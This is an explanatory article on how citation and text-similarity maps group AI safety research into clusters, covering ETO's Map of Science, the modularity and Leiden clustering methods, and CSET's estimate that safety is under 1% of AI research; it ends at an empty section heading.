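# Citation maps and topic clusters of the AI safety literature

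## What a map of a research literature shows, and why AI safety research is mapped

A map of a research literature shows how published papers relate to one another. To make one, researchers collect many papers, record every link of a chosen kind between them, such as citations or similar wording, and use an algorithm to sort the papers into groups. Information scientists call this science mapping. According to ISKO's *science mapping*, an encyclopedia entry from the International Society for Knowledge Organization, they have used it to build classifications of research by starting with the papers instead of a list of subjects. In recent years, several teams have applied it to AI safety, which in its usual technical sense is research on how to identify and prevent unintended behaviour in AI systems.

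The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes the *Map of Science*, one of the maps that include AI safety research. ETO is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The map groups hundreds of millions of scholarly publications into over 91,000 research clusters and shows each cluster as a dot.

### One dot and its neighbours

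ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* narrows 84 clusters that concern both AI and cybersecurity to the eight that are both large (at least 1,000 articles from the last five years) and growing fast. Cluster 28702, "Security and Safety of Language Models", has the highest growth rating of the eight, 99.97, which means that over three years it grew faster than 99.97% of the clusters on the map. It is also unusually large, since most clusters hold some hundreds of articles.

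According to ETO's *Documentation* for the map, a dot's size reflects the number of papers in the cluster from the past five years, and its colour shows the most common discipline among them. Two dots lie close together when articles in one cluster often cite articles in the other and when their titles and abstracts are similar. The clusters nearest to cluster 28702 are therefore likely, but not certain, to be the ones with which its papers have the strongest ties. Showing exactly how near each cluster is to every other would take thousands of dimensions, and the map has only two, so some clusters with strong ties end up further apart than they should. A dot at the edge of the map is thus only weak evidence that its papers have few ties to other clusters. ETO also calculates the strength of the links between each pair of clusters, which is much better evidence.

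The algorithm formed the language-model security cluster using only papers and the links between them, without ETO defining the topic first. A language model later wrote the cluster's title from its main fields, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central papers. According to ETO's *New update to the Map of Science*, before ETO added such titles, users had only an ID number and a list of keywords and had to work out the theme themselves.

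The map does not include unpublished work or research published only in China-based journals. If a company tests its own language model for weaknesses and keeps the results in-house, for example, that work is not counted in cluster 28702. The map also has limited data on the last year or two because the databases behind it are slow to add new work.

### What counts as a link

Two early papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a machine learning system fail, illustrate the kinds of link that map-makers use. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015) cites "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2014), which is a *direct citation*. Any later paper that cites both creates a *co-citation* link between them. Two papers are linked by *bibliographic coupling* if they cite the same earlier papers. The 2014 and 2015 papers are also linked by *shared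 authors*, because two people worked on both, as Toner and Acharya (2022) mention in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Finally, a program can link papers by *similar text*, comparing the wording of their titles and abstracts. These two titles have no words in common, so any similarity would have to come from the abstracts.

The choice among these links affects what a map can show. Co-citation takes time to build up because later papers must first cite a work, whereas a paper's reference list and abstract are available from the day it appears. Direct citation runs one way, so a researcher can cite a colleague for years without being cited back. *Mapping scientific communities at scale* (2025), which deals with links between authors, contrasts this with co-authorship, which is always mutual. It also rates open citation data as still in need of improvement, while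 good co-authorship records are already available. A map built from text would place two groups that share a vocabulary side by side even if they don't read each other's work, while a map built from citations would keep them apart.

All of these links measure association, which ISKO distinguishes from relations of meaning such as "is a kind of". A citation is not a sign of agreement, since a paper also has to cite the work it sets out to refute.

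A *cluster* is a group of papers more strongly linked to one another than to the rest of the literature. ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters gives the example of tree frogs: people who study them tend to cite earlier work on them, and may also be more likely to cite people they know. The resulting group can reflect a topic, a common language or a circle of colleagues, and often some mixture. Occasionally the papers have nothing identifiable in common. Toner and Acharya, using an older version of the map based on citations alone, found a cluster that combined papers on interpreting AI models with papers on negotiation and on English classes. ETO has since added text similarity to its clustering method, and its *Big changes to the Map of Science* gives mismatched groups like this as the reason.

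### Isolation and crowding

Funders and researchers use maps of AI safety research to ask whether a line of safety work is cut off from the rest of AI research, and which topics have too many or too few people working on them. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a 2022 map of work on getting AI systems to act as people intend, raises both questions. It suggests that funding agencies compare its clusters with experts' handmade lists of topics, because a mismatch may point to a neglected area, and it examines how well one of the clusters connects with the others. Toner and Acharya also examined how safety research relates to other machine learning research, and ended by asking whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn attention away from related problems.

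*Isolation* means that a body of work has fewer links with other research than expected for its size. Suppose that safety papers make up 2% of all AI papers. If other AI researchers chose their references without regard to topic, about 2% of their citations would go to safety papers. Practically every speciality falls short of that baseline because researchers do consider topic, so the useful test is whether safety work falls further short than specialities of similar size. Safety researchers might cite mainstream machine learning heavily but rarely be cited in return, and a count that combines both directions would hide this imbalance.

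Clustering algorithms group papers that have many links to each other and few to papers outside the group, so every cluster on the map is somewhat self-contained by construction. The existence of a safety cluster therefore does not show that the field is unusually self-contained.

A topic is *crowded* when it already has so much work that further work on it adds less than it would on another topic. No map records how much another paper would add. The largest of the eight clusters that ETO picked out is "Privacy and Security in Federated Learning" (federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with their separate owners), with 5,020 papers in five years. Another paper there may still be well worth writing if many hard problems remain, while a topic with a dozen papers could already be crowded if those papers settled most of what there was to settle. A large dot on a map is therefore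 a reason to ask someone who knows the problems whether the topic is crowded.

### People, papers and citations

Much of the trouble with the crowding question comes from confusing three quantities. If ten people work full-time on a safety topic for a year, the *effort* is ten years of researchers' time, plus whatever money they spent. If they publish four papers, those papers are the *output*. The *influence* is the use that others make of the papers, and if other papers cite those four a thousand times, the citations are a rough measure of it.

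A funder would think this topic tiny from its paper count and enormous from its citation count, but neither is a count of the ten people involved. ETO's map would not show the topic separately, because ETO dissolves any cluster of fewer than 50 articles and moves its papers into the clusters they are most strongly linked to. The citations could come from a hundred teams that took up the topic, in which case far more than ten people now work on it, or from a thousand authors who each mentioned the papers once in an introduction and moved on.

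Most figures that people quote from the maps measure output or influence. The size of a dot and the number of papers on a topic both measure output. Citation counts measure influence. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an average of 28 citations for AI safety articles, compared with 16 for AI articles overall, but these figures don't show how many people wrote the articles or how long they took.

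### Where AI safety begins and ends

All of these numbers depend on which papers count as AI safety, and there is no official list. The field has no standard journal and no category of its own in the main repositories. Toner and Acharya call the term "AI safety" a "fuzzy catch-all" and use it narrowly, for technical research on unintended behaviour. They look for three areas within that research. Robustness research deals with systems that generally work well but fail under deliberate attack or in unfamiliar settings. Interpretability research tries to make a model's inner workings understandable to people. In reward learning, a system learns its objective from humans instead of being given a fixed one.

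Drawing even a narrow boundary takes judgement. The two authors hesitated over research on robots that learn by copying a demonstration, since much of it has little to do with safety, but they eventually included it. One cluster, mostly of such work, contains 2,252 of their 15,197 papers, about one in seven.

ETO's definition, which is "broad by design", includes research that aims to make deployed AI systems do what their makers intend with few harmful side effects. It covers the three narrow areas as well as bias, fairness implementation, testing, monitoring and user training. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists gender bias and algorithmic fairness among the prominent clusters under this definition, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The broad sense of AI safety generally adds security, fairness, privacy and similar concerns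 to the narrow one, though ETO's version leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning.

ETO's broad definition still ordinarily excludes research agendas, arguments about what fairness ought to mean, and studies of safety research itself, and ETO is wary of including public policy papers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), one of the best-known papers with "AI safety" in its title, turned general worries about AI into a set of technical problems for researchers to work on. On a strict reading, the rule on agendas would probably exclude it. Toner and Acharya's narrow count also omits it, because they found it in a cluster of mostly philosophical and futurist writing, which they described in an appendix and left out of their total.

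Other teams have defined the field differently. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes how Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched for research on "trustworthy AI" using keywords from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers only work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that is relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents.

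| Boundary | Drawn by | What the count covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, narrow (three technical areas) | Toner and Acharya | All papers in eight clusters | 15,197 |
| AI safety, broad | ETO | English-language articles of 2018–2023 that a classifier selected one by one | About 45,000 |
| Trustworthy AI | Toney and Probasco, as reported by ETO | Articles from the last five years in 18 clusters | 29,858 |
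| Safe AI development | IAPS | Relevant papers from three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 |

The rows differ in counting method as well as definition. A count of whole clusters includes the irrelevant papers in them and misses relevant papers elsewhere, while a classifier makes errors on individual articles. It is therefore risky to treat the gap between the narrow estimate of safety's share of AI research (under 1%) and the broad one (about 2%) as the fairness and security work. The threshold for counting a cluster as safety research also varies. Toner and Acharya dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant to safety, but the "AI safety" filter on ETO's current map accepts a cluster if at least 10% of its recent articles qualify.

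How "AI safety" is defined can also affect how isolated the field looks. Research on bias or on attacks against image classifiers often studies the same systems as mainstream machine learning and has many reasons to cite it. Including such research may make AI safety look well connected, even if a smaller group of papers within it, such as those on the alignment of future systems, has hardly any links to the rest.

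## How papers are grouped by citations and by text

The choice of links and the settings of the clustering algorithm both affect which topics appear, so a topic that looks tiny on one map can look substantial on another map of the same papers. An example with four imaginary papers shows how this happens.

### Four papers and their references

Papers A and B both cite two older works, X and Y. Paper C cites Y and Z, and paper D cites only Z. None of these seven direct citations links one of the four newer papers to another.

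Co-citation links the older works (X, Y and Z) by how many papers cite both. A and B each cite X and Y, so the X–Y link has a strength of 2. Only C cites both Y and Z, so that link has a strength of 1. No paper cites both X and Z, so they have no link. Bibliographic coupling links the newer papers (A, B, C and D) by how many references they share. A and B share two references, so their link has a strength of 2. C shares Y with A and B, and Z with D, so the A–C, B–C and C–D links each have a strength of 1.

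The same seven citations therefore produce a map of X, Y and Z in one case and a map of A, B, C and D in the other. Researchers who want newer papers on a co-citation map have to add them afterwards, by assigning each one to the clusters that contain its references. Boyack and Klavans (2010) do this in *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation* and let a paper count partly towards more than one cluster.

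Co-citation links two papers only after later papers cite both, so *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) calls it most suitable for older papers. Coupling is weaker for the oldest papers in a collection if map-makers count only references to other papers in that collection, because the oldest papers have few such references to share. Direct citation covers the years more evenly, but it needs a collection that spans a long period, because papers from the same few years seldom cite one another.

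Kessler proposed bibliographic coupling in 1963 and used it to show what physicists were working on at the time. Small and Marshakova each described co-citation in 1973, and it soon became the standard. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, suggest that this was partly because computing capacity was limited. The Science Citation Index for 1972 alone held 93,800 papers with 867,600 references, far too many to cluster at the time. Small and Griffith made the first map of all science in 1974 from only 1,832 highly cited works, most of which they sorted into 115 clusters. Co-citation suited this approach because it groups cited works. The first direct-citation map of all science appeared in 2012.

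### Long reference lists and famous papers

Raw counts favour papers with long reference lists, which have more chances to share a reference with other papers. Map-makers correct for this by *normalising* the links, commonly by dividing the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two papers' reference counts. C has two references and D has one, so their link becomes 1 ÷ √(2 × 1), or 0.71.

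| Pair | Shared references | Raw strength | Normalised strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | X, Y | 2 | 1.00 |
| A–C | Y | 1 | 0.50 |
| B–C | Y | 1 | 0.50 |
| C–D | Z | 1 | 0.71 |

On the raw counts, C is as close to A and B as it is to D. After normalisation, its closest neighbour is D, because D cites only Z. In an earlier study of 7,121 journals, Boyack, Klavans and a colleague found that normalised links gave far more accurate maps than raw counts. But they also cite a comparison of 8,305 journals in which simple yes-or-no links did best among the methods that used only text or only citations, a result they call somewhat counterintuitive.

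Normalising for length doesn't correct for references that everybody cites. Suppose Y is "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. Sharing that reference is very weak evidence that two papers have the same topic. If the map-maker drops Y, A and B still share X, and C and D still share Z, but the two pairs are no longer linked. When Boyack and Klavans built their coupling map, they removed every reference that more than 500 papers in their collection had cited, because such references join unrelated papers into oversized clusters.

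Such a cut could change how isolated safety research looks. If the only references a group of safety papers shared with the rest of machine learning were a few famous architecture papers, the map would show no connection between the two once those references were dropped.

### From links to clusters

An algorithm needs a score for telling a good division from a bad one. The usual score is *modularity*:

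modularity = the sum over all clusters of [ (link weight inside the cluster ÷ total link weight) − *g* × (summed degree ÷ twice the total link weight)² ]

A paper's *degree* is the total weight of its links, and a cluster's summed degree is the total of its papers' degrees. The squared term is the share of all link weight we would expect inside the cluster if every paper kept its degree but its links led to random papers. The *resolution* setting, *g*, is normally 1.

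The raw coupling links in the example have a total weight of 5. A, B and C each have a degree of 3, and D has a degree of 1. If the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}, links inside them carry 3 of the 5 units of weight, or 0.6. The share expected by chance is (6 ÷ 10)² + (4 ÷ 10)², or 0.52, so this division scores 0.6 − 0.52 = 0.08. That is higher than any other way of grouping the four papers, including a single cluster of all four, which scores 1 − 1 = 0.

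With *g* set to 0.5, the two clusters score 0.6 − 0.26 = 0.34 and the single cluster scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the map now has one topic, although the papers and their references have not changed. The map switches from one topic to two at a *g* of about 0.83. Above about 2.2, the algorithm separates A and B, which have identical reference lists, while C and D stay together until *g* reaches about 3.3. A and B separate first because they have so many links that the formula gives a fairly high expected strength for the link between them.

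There is no single correct value of *g*, so map-makers generally choose one that gives clusters of a useful size. The choice has a large effect. *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (Bascur, Verberne and colleagues, 2024) compared citation maps of the same 2.9 million biomedical papers at three settings, each ten times the one before, and the maps had 297, 2,469 and 21,659 clusters. Anyone judging whether a safety topic is crowded therefore needs to know the resolution before comparing the size of its cluster with one from another map.

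Modularity also has a *resolution limit*, which means that maximising it can merge small clusters even when they are distinct. An alternative score, the Constant Potts Model, avoids this. It adds up the link weight inside each cluster and subtracts *g* for every pair of papers in it, so *g* acts as a threshold for how densely linked a cluster must be. With the raw coupling links, {A, B} and {C, D} is never the highest-scoring grouping, and for most values of *g* below 1 the highest-scoring one puts A, B and C together and leaves D alone. With the normalised links, {A, B} and {C, D} scores highest for any *g* between about 0.3 and 0.7. Whether D belongs to a topic or stands alone therefore depends on two technical decisions that most users of a map never see.

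### How the Leiden algorithm finds clusters

Four papers can be divided into groups in 15 ways and ten papers in 115,975, and the number grows so quickly that no computer can check every division of a real literature. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) introduced the Leiden algorithm, which is designed to find good divisions without checking them all. It can use either of the two scores. With modularity and a *g* of 1, it works as follows.

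1. Every paper starts in a cluster of its own. In the example this scores −0.28.
2. The algorithm takes papers from a queue in random order and moves each one to whichever neighbouring cluster raises the score most. If B comes first, it joins A, and the score rises to −0.06. C could then join A and B for a gain of 0.04 or join D for a gain of 0.14, so it joins D and the score reaches 0.08. When a paper moves, its neighbours outside the new cluster go back in the queue.
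3. Once the queue is empty, the algorithm re-examines each cluster from the inside. It starts again from single papers and merges them into subgroups, but only where the links are strong enough and the merger raises the score. It chooses among the possible mergers at random, with better ones more likely. A cluster made of two loosely joined halves can come apart at this stage.
4. Each subgroup becomes a single point, and the links between subgroups are added together. The algorithm then repeats the process on this smaller network, starting from the clusters it found in step 2, until nothing changes.

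The older Louvain algorithm lacks step 3, so it can produce clusters whose parts are not connected to each other. This can happen when one paper is the only bridge between two groups in a cluster, and Louvain moves that paper to another cluster where it fits better. Louvain moves papers one at a time, and each remaining paper still has most of its links inside the cluster, so the rest stay where they are. The map then shows the two groups as one topic although no links inside the cluster connect them. In a citation network of 9.8 million papers from the Web of Science database, Traag and colleagues found that more than 5% of Louvain's clusters were disconnected in this way after the first pass.

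On that network, the best modularity scores were nearly the same, at 0.7911 for Louvain and 0.7951 for Leiden, so the problem would have been hard to detect from the scores. A high score is therefore poor evidence that each cluster is a coherent topic.

Leiden guarantees that every cluster is connected, though weakly connected clusters can survive the early passes. On the Web of Science network, it took over 750 passes on average to reach one that left the clusters unchanged. Leiden makes random choices, so two runs can give different results. ETO's current map uses Leiden. CSET's *Research and Patent Clusters Dataset* mentions that different runs often put the same document in different clusters, which is why ETO discards unstable links before the final run.

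### Grouping papers by their wording

A text map starts from *embeddings*. A language model turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of usually several hundred numbers, so that papers with similar content get similar lists. A program then compares two lists by calculating their *cosine similarity*. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96.

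The normalised coupling links above use the same calculation. If 1 means that a paper cites a work and 0 means that it doesn't, A's list for X, Y and Z is (1, 1, 0) and C's is (0, 1, 1). The cosine similarity of these two lists is 0.5. A text map and a coupling map can therefore differ only in what the lists contain.

There are two common ways to group papers by their embeddings. One is to build a network from the embeddings and cluster it like a citation network. *Changing topic bias in biomedical science maps* (Bascur, Costas and Verberne, 2024) linked each paper to the 20 papers with the most similar embeddings, then clustered the resulting network with the Leiden algorithm.

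The other route first uses a program called UMAP to shorten each paper's list from several hundred numbers to a handful, while keeping the paper as close as possible to its nearest neighbours. A second program, HDBSCAN, then makes each densely packed region of papers a cluster. BERTopic, a popular software package, runs these steps in order and describes each cluster by the words that are unusually common in it. A person or a language model can turn those words into a title. HDBSCAN leaves papers in sparse regions out of every cluster, so a count of papers by topic may omit some of the literature without showing it. The user also has to choose a minimum cluster size, which has much the same effect as the resolution setting.

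Grouping papers by text can bring together work on the same problem from communities that don't read each other's papers. However, it can also group unrelated papers that share vocabulary. AI researchers and biologists both write about "alignment", but biologists use the word for matching up DNA sequences, and a method that counts shared words could put their papers together. Embeddings are less prone to this error because the model that produces them takes account of the surrounding words. But Bascur and colleagues suspect that embeddings fail to distinguish some organisms because scientists write very similar sentences about different species. Embeddings might also fail to distinguish papers that try the same attack on different AI systems.

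Some text maps also contain citation information. Bascur, Costas and Verberne used SPECTER, a model trained on examples of which papers cite which. A map made from its embeddings may therefore agree with a citation map partly because both draw on citations.

### Why distances in a flat picture mislead

If four papers are all equally similar to one another, they could sit at the corners of a pyramid with equal edges in three dimensions, but no arrangement on a flat page keeps all six distances the same. If they are placed at the corners of a square, the two diagonally opposite pairs are 41% further apart than the other four pairs, and a reader would naturally assume they are less similar.

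Mapping thousands of papers requires more compromises. UMAP gives priority to near neighbours, so the size of a group of dots and the distance between far-apart groups mean little.

Flat layouts also depend on their random starting points. Boyack and Klavans ran a layout program from different starting points on a network of about 2.1 million documents, then clustered the papers using their positions and the links the program had kept. Pairs of these clusterings had an agreement score of only 0.32, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They then combined ten runs at a time, keeping only pairs of papers that had been clustered together in at least six of them. Agreement between the combined results rose to over 0.80.

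It is safer to find clusters in the original links, or in embeddings with more than two dimensions, and draw the two-dimensional map afterwards. If the clusters come from the map itself, its distortions carry over into the topics. BERTopic, for example, reduces embeddings to five dimensions by default before clustering.

### Which links give the most accurate clusters

No list of the true topics of science exists to check clusters against, so any test of a grouping method needs a substitute. Boyack and Klavans gathered 2,153,769 biomedical articles from 2004 to 2008 and clustered them by bibliographic coupling, by co-citation, by direct citation, and by a hybrid that treated words in the titles and abstracts as extra references. They used the same clustering method each time, so differences in the results should come from how the articles were linked.

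The researchers judged the clusters by two measures. *Textual coherence* is how much more similar the wording is within a cluster than within a random cluster of the same size. *Grant concentration* rests on the assumption that articles funded by one grant usually belong to one topic. About 263,000 of the articles acknowledged a grant from the US National Institutes of Health that had produced at least four articles. The researchers ranked the clusters by their share of these grant-funded articles and went down the list until they had covered 80% of the links between articles and grants. Grant concentration is the share of articles in those clusters that were grant-funded.

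| Links | Articles placed in a cluster | Textual coherence | Grant concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic coupling | 96.62% | 0.0860 | 0.2706 |
| Co-citation | 98.37% | 0.0817 | 0.2621 |
| Direct citation | 92.68% | 0.0614 | 0.2480 |
| Hybrid of coupling and words | 96.83% | 0.0875 | 0.2752 |

Coupling did slightly better than co-citation, and direct citation did clearly worse than both. The hybrid beat coupling by 1.7% on both measures. Its lead on coherence was expected because it used the words that coherence measures, but none of the maps used the grants. About 12% of all the articles had a qualifying grant, so even the best map only slightly more than doubled that rate. Grant concentration also doesn't measure whether the articles in a cluster share the same grant. The researchers calculated a second index grant by grant, and it gave the same ranking with wider gaps.

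In their 2015 paper, Klavans and Boyack found that direct citation did better than either of the other two methods. They attributed its earlier poor results to the five-year collection, in which many papers had little chance to cite one another, so they ran a new comparison with 48.5 million documents and over 582 million citations from 1996 to 2012. This time they measured accuracy using articles with at least 100 references. Such an article is often a review of one topic, so an accurate map should put most of its references into a few clusters.

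The comparison was slightly uneven because the coupling map used papers from one year, the co-citation map used papers from three, and the direct citation map used papers from seventeen. A reference list is also a set of direct citations, so it is a less independent benchmark than grants. The two studies are still compatible, since coupling seems better for a snapshot of recent work and direct citation for the long history of a subject.

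### Topics that maps find and topics they scatter

An average over millions of papers can hide large differences between topics. Bascur and colleagues looked for these differences in their set of 2,941,119 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They took 10,191 topics from the headings that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. For each topic, they selected the clusters with the most papers on that topic until the clusters covered a quarter, half or three-quarters of the topic's papers. They calculated *purity*, the share of papers in the selected clusters that were on the topic. If the three selected clusters hold 100, 200 and 300 papers and each contains ten on the topic, purity is 30 ÷ 600, or 0.05.

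The map made from citations and the map made from shared phrases in titles and abstracts both did best on diseases, organisms, anatomy, medical techniques and psychology, and worst on health care, scientific disciplines, information science and geographical places. On the citation map, diseases came first and places last under all 45 combinations of settings. Citations did better relative to text when the clusters were small and when the task was to find most of a topic's papers instead of only a quarter of them.

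In the later study, which covered 4,142,511 papers, Bascur and colleagues replaced shared phrases with embeddings. Citations alone now did worse than text for most kinds of topic. They gave higher purity than text for only 20–30% of disease topics, but for 60–70% of organism topics. The network that combined citations with embeddings did best overall, which agrees with Boyack and Klavans's result for their much simpler hybrid.

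Some topics do badly because a paper usually has several topics but most maps put it in only one cluster. Held and Velden, whose work Bascur and colleagues discuss, looked for the field of invasive biology on a citation map and found its papers scattered among clusters about individual species. There was plenty of research on invasions, but it didn't form its own cluster because the papers had stronger links to other work on the same animal or plant.

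### From biomedicine to AI

Except for Klavans and Boyack's 2015 comparison, which covered all of science, these large tests used only biomedical papers, partly because biomedicine has the data needed to judge the groupings. Few other fields have records linking grants to articles, and Bascur and colleagues know of no other subject index that covers papers on a comparable scale. Information science topics did poorly in their first study, but this is only weak evidence that AI research might too, because those topics came from a medical database.

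Boyack and Klavans summarise two small studies that are closer to AI. One used 4,330 machine learning articles with known subjects and found that adding citations to text made a program 3–4% more accurate at classifying them. The other used fewer than 7,000 computing documents and found that coupling did better than text and that co-citation did worst, probably because the collection lacked citations from outside. Both studies support using citations in a map of AI papers, but they are far smaller than a real map and neither includes safety as a topic.

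The ranking of link types may also differ in AI. In the 2010 test, direct citation came last overall but first for articles funded by equipment grants, and Boyack and Klavans left the reason to future work. AI researchers often cite a model, dataset or benchmark because they used it, much as a biologist might cite an instrument. If that kind of citation explains the result, direct citation could do better on AI papers than it did on biomedical ones. But research on language model safety is so recent that many of its papers have had little time to cite one another, which favours coupling or text.

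The 2010 test also left out articles with no abstract or fewer than five references, which excluded about a quarter of the biomedical records. AI safety researchers publish a good deal on forums and company websites, often without a formal reference list, so even the best citation method has little data for grouping that work.

Safety papers may well be scattered across clusters, as invasive biology papers are. A paper on making robots learn safely can cite mostly robotics, and a paper on attacks against image classifiers can cite mostly computer vision. A map could group each paper with others on the same kind of system and have no cluster for the safety problem they share. Bascur, Costas and Verberne give the example of someone who looks for research on a particular country, finds few or no clusters about it and wrongly concludes that hardly anyone studies it. A funder looking for a neglected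 safety topic could make the same mistake. The best protection is to search for individual papers before trusting a gap on the map.

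## Maps built from citations alone

Toner and Acharya's CSET brief of February 2022 is the most thorough search for AI safety research on a map made only from citations. It came out nine months before ChatGPT, none of its safety clusters is mainly about language models, and the map it used no longer exists, so its figures are out of date. It is still useful because it shows where safety papers end up when an algorithm groups them by citations, and because later searches have had the same problems.

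### The map that CSET used

To build the map described in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) combined four databases of scholarly literature, one of them Chinese, and removed duplicates, which left 237.6 million documents. More than half had no recorded citations or references, so they could not go on a citation map. The team ran the Leiden algorithm on the roughly 55 million articles that had at least one of each. They tried 20 resolution settings and kept the one that brought the average cluster closest to their target of several hundred articles. They then dissolved the clusters with fewer than 50 articles, which left 126,915 clusters. Finally, they added articles that had only references or only citations, each to the cluster with which it had the most links.

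The team also tested the method on trial versions that covered fewer years, which had an average modularity of 0.183. When a map has many small clusters, almost no links are expected to fall inside them by chance, so this score means that fewer than one in five citation links stayed inside a cluster. In a second test, an average of only 24% of a review article's references were in the same cluster as the review.

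Most citations on such a map therefore cross cluster boundaries, so a cluster of safety papers can still have many links to the rest of machine learning.

### From keywords to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya drew up a list of 25 search terms from three overviews of safety research. The terms included "adversarial example", "safe exploration", "inverse reinforcement learning" and "AI alignment". They then narrowed the map in three steps:

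1. They selected the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a search term and at least 50% were AI papers. There were 42. The 5% bar was low because a cluster might be full of relevant papers that used other words.
2. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each cluster and dropped those that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction or electronic health records. This left 13.
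3. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 to estimate what share of its papers were relevant, give or take 10 percentage points. Eight clusters reached 40%.

| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples: attacks and defences | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and hidden backdoors in models | 967 | 82% |
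| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback (cluster 24156) | 1,352 | 81% (56% in the appendix) |
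| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback (cluster 78510) | 435 | 62% (59% in the appendix) |
| All eight | | 15,197 | |

The cluster on adversarial examples contains 29% of all these papers and 72% of those in the robustness clusters. The topic's actual share is higher, because the other two robustness clusters also include some work on it.

Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance gives about 12,700 relevant papers, so roughly 2,500 of the 15,197 are on other topics. The same calculation gives about 530 relevant papers in the five clusters that failed the third step. One of those clusters was about data visualisation and another about how neural networks represent language. The 40% cut therefore kept far more unrelated papers than it removed safety papers, but the safety papers it removed were all on interpretability.

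### Less than 1% of AI research

For comparison, Toner and Acharya counted the papers in every cluster where more than 50% of the papers were about AI. They found nearly 2,000 such clusters, containing over 1.9 million papers. The eight safety clusters contain 0.8% as many papers, so they estimate that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research.

Both numbers in this fraction are rough. A cluster can qualify as an AI cluster even if almost half of its papers are not about AI, and many AI clusters are about applying AI to another field. For example, CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* describes a medical cluster on detecting skin cancer from images, where 50–75% of the papers were AI papers. The safety and AI counts also leave out relevant papers outside the clusters they include.

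The estimate of "less than 1%" is plausible for the narrow sense of AI safety, but not proven. Reaching 1% of the 1.9 million papers would take about 19,000 relevant papers, or 6,300 more than the eight clusters seem to hold. The five rejected clusters contain about 530 of these additional papers, and nobody has counted how many are scattered across the rest of the map. Later estimates use different definitions and methods.

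### Where reward learning and writing on AI risk ended up

All three reward-learning clusters were about human–robot interaction. Toner and Acharya found this unsurprising, since reward learning mostly uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which researchers had used most in robotics. Some of the researchers wanted to solve the safety problem of giving an AI system the right goal, but much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning fits the idea of AI safety less well than robustness or interpretability does.

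The algorithm had no information about why anyone wrote a paper. It grouped reward-learning papers with robotics papers because the two cited each other. This is some evidence against the view that safety work is isolated, since at least one safety topic was thoroughly mixed with mainstream research. But it also means a safety researcher who worked on robots' goals and seldom heard from roboticists would be hard to find on the map.

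General writing on AI risk formed a separate cluster of 1,268 papers. It covered superintelligence, the risks of advanced AI, the philosophy of intelligence, public attitudes to AI, futurism and a little technical safety research. Toner and Acharya judged 41% of it relevant, which was enough to pass their third step, but the cluster had already failed the first because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI papers. Whether it counted as safety research therefore depended on a program that labels papers as AI or not. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* advises analysts to rely on a cluster's AI share only if at least half of its papers have such a label.

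The separate cluster is consistent with the common impression that general writing about AI risk and technical safety work form different literatures, but it isn't strong evidence for it. The most-cited work in the cluster is a popular book of futurism, and a direct-citation map links every paper to the books it cites. A few famous books could therefore hold such a varied cluster together even if the papers had little else in common. Testing whether the cluster is isolated would also require a count of citations between it and the technical clusters, which the brief doesn't give.

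### Problems with the brief

Toner and Acharya's search terms limited what they could find, because they examined only clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of the terms. They also searched with Chinese translations of the terms, but found no further clusters. They warn that many relevant papers are probably elsewhere on the map. For example, a paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning might be in a general deep reinforcement learning cluster, which they would not count as safety research.

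The main table and the appendix disagree on the share of relevant papers in two of the reward-learning clusters. For cluster 78510, the gap (62% and 59%) is well within each estimate's 10-point margin. For cluster 24156, the gap (81% and 56%) is much larger than that margin, and the brief doesn't explain it. It could be a copying error or a change of mind about robots that learn by copying demonstrations, a topic included only after some hesitation. If the appendix is right, the total number of relevant papers falls only from about 12,700 to 12,400, but the relevant share of reward learning falls from 72% to 63%.

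CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, six months before the brief came out, so the eight clusters it described no longer existed in their original form. This was a bigger problem for anyone who wanted to check the work. Toner and Acharya listed the most similar new cluster for each old one and described the matches as fairly close.

### Eighteen clusters of trustworthy AI

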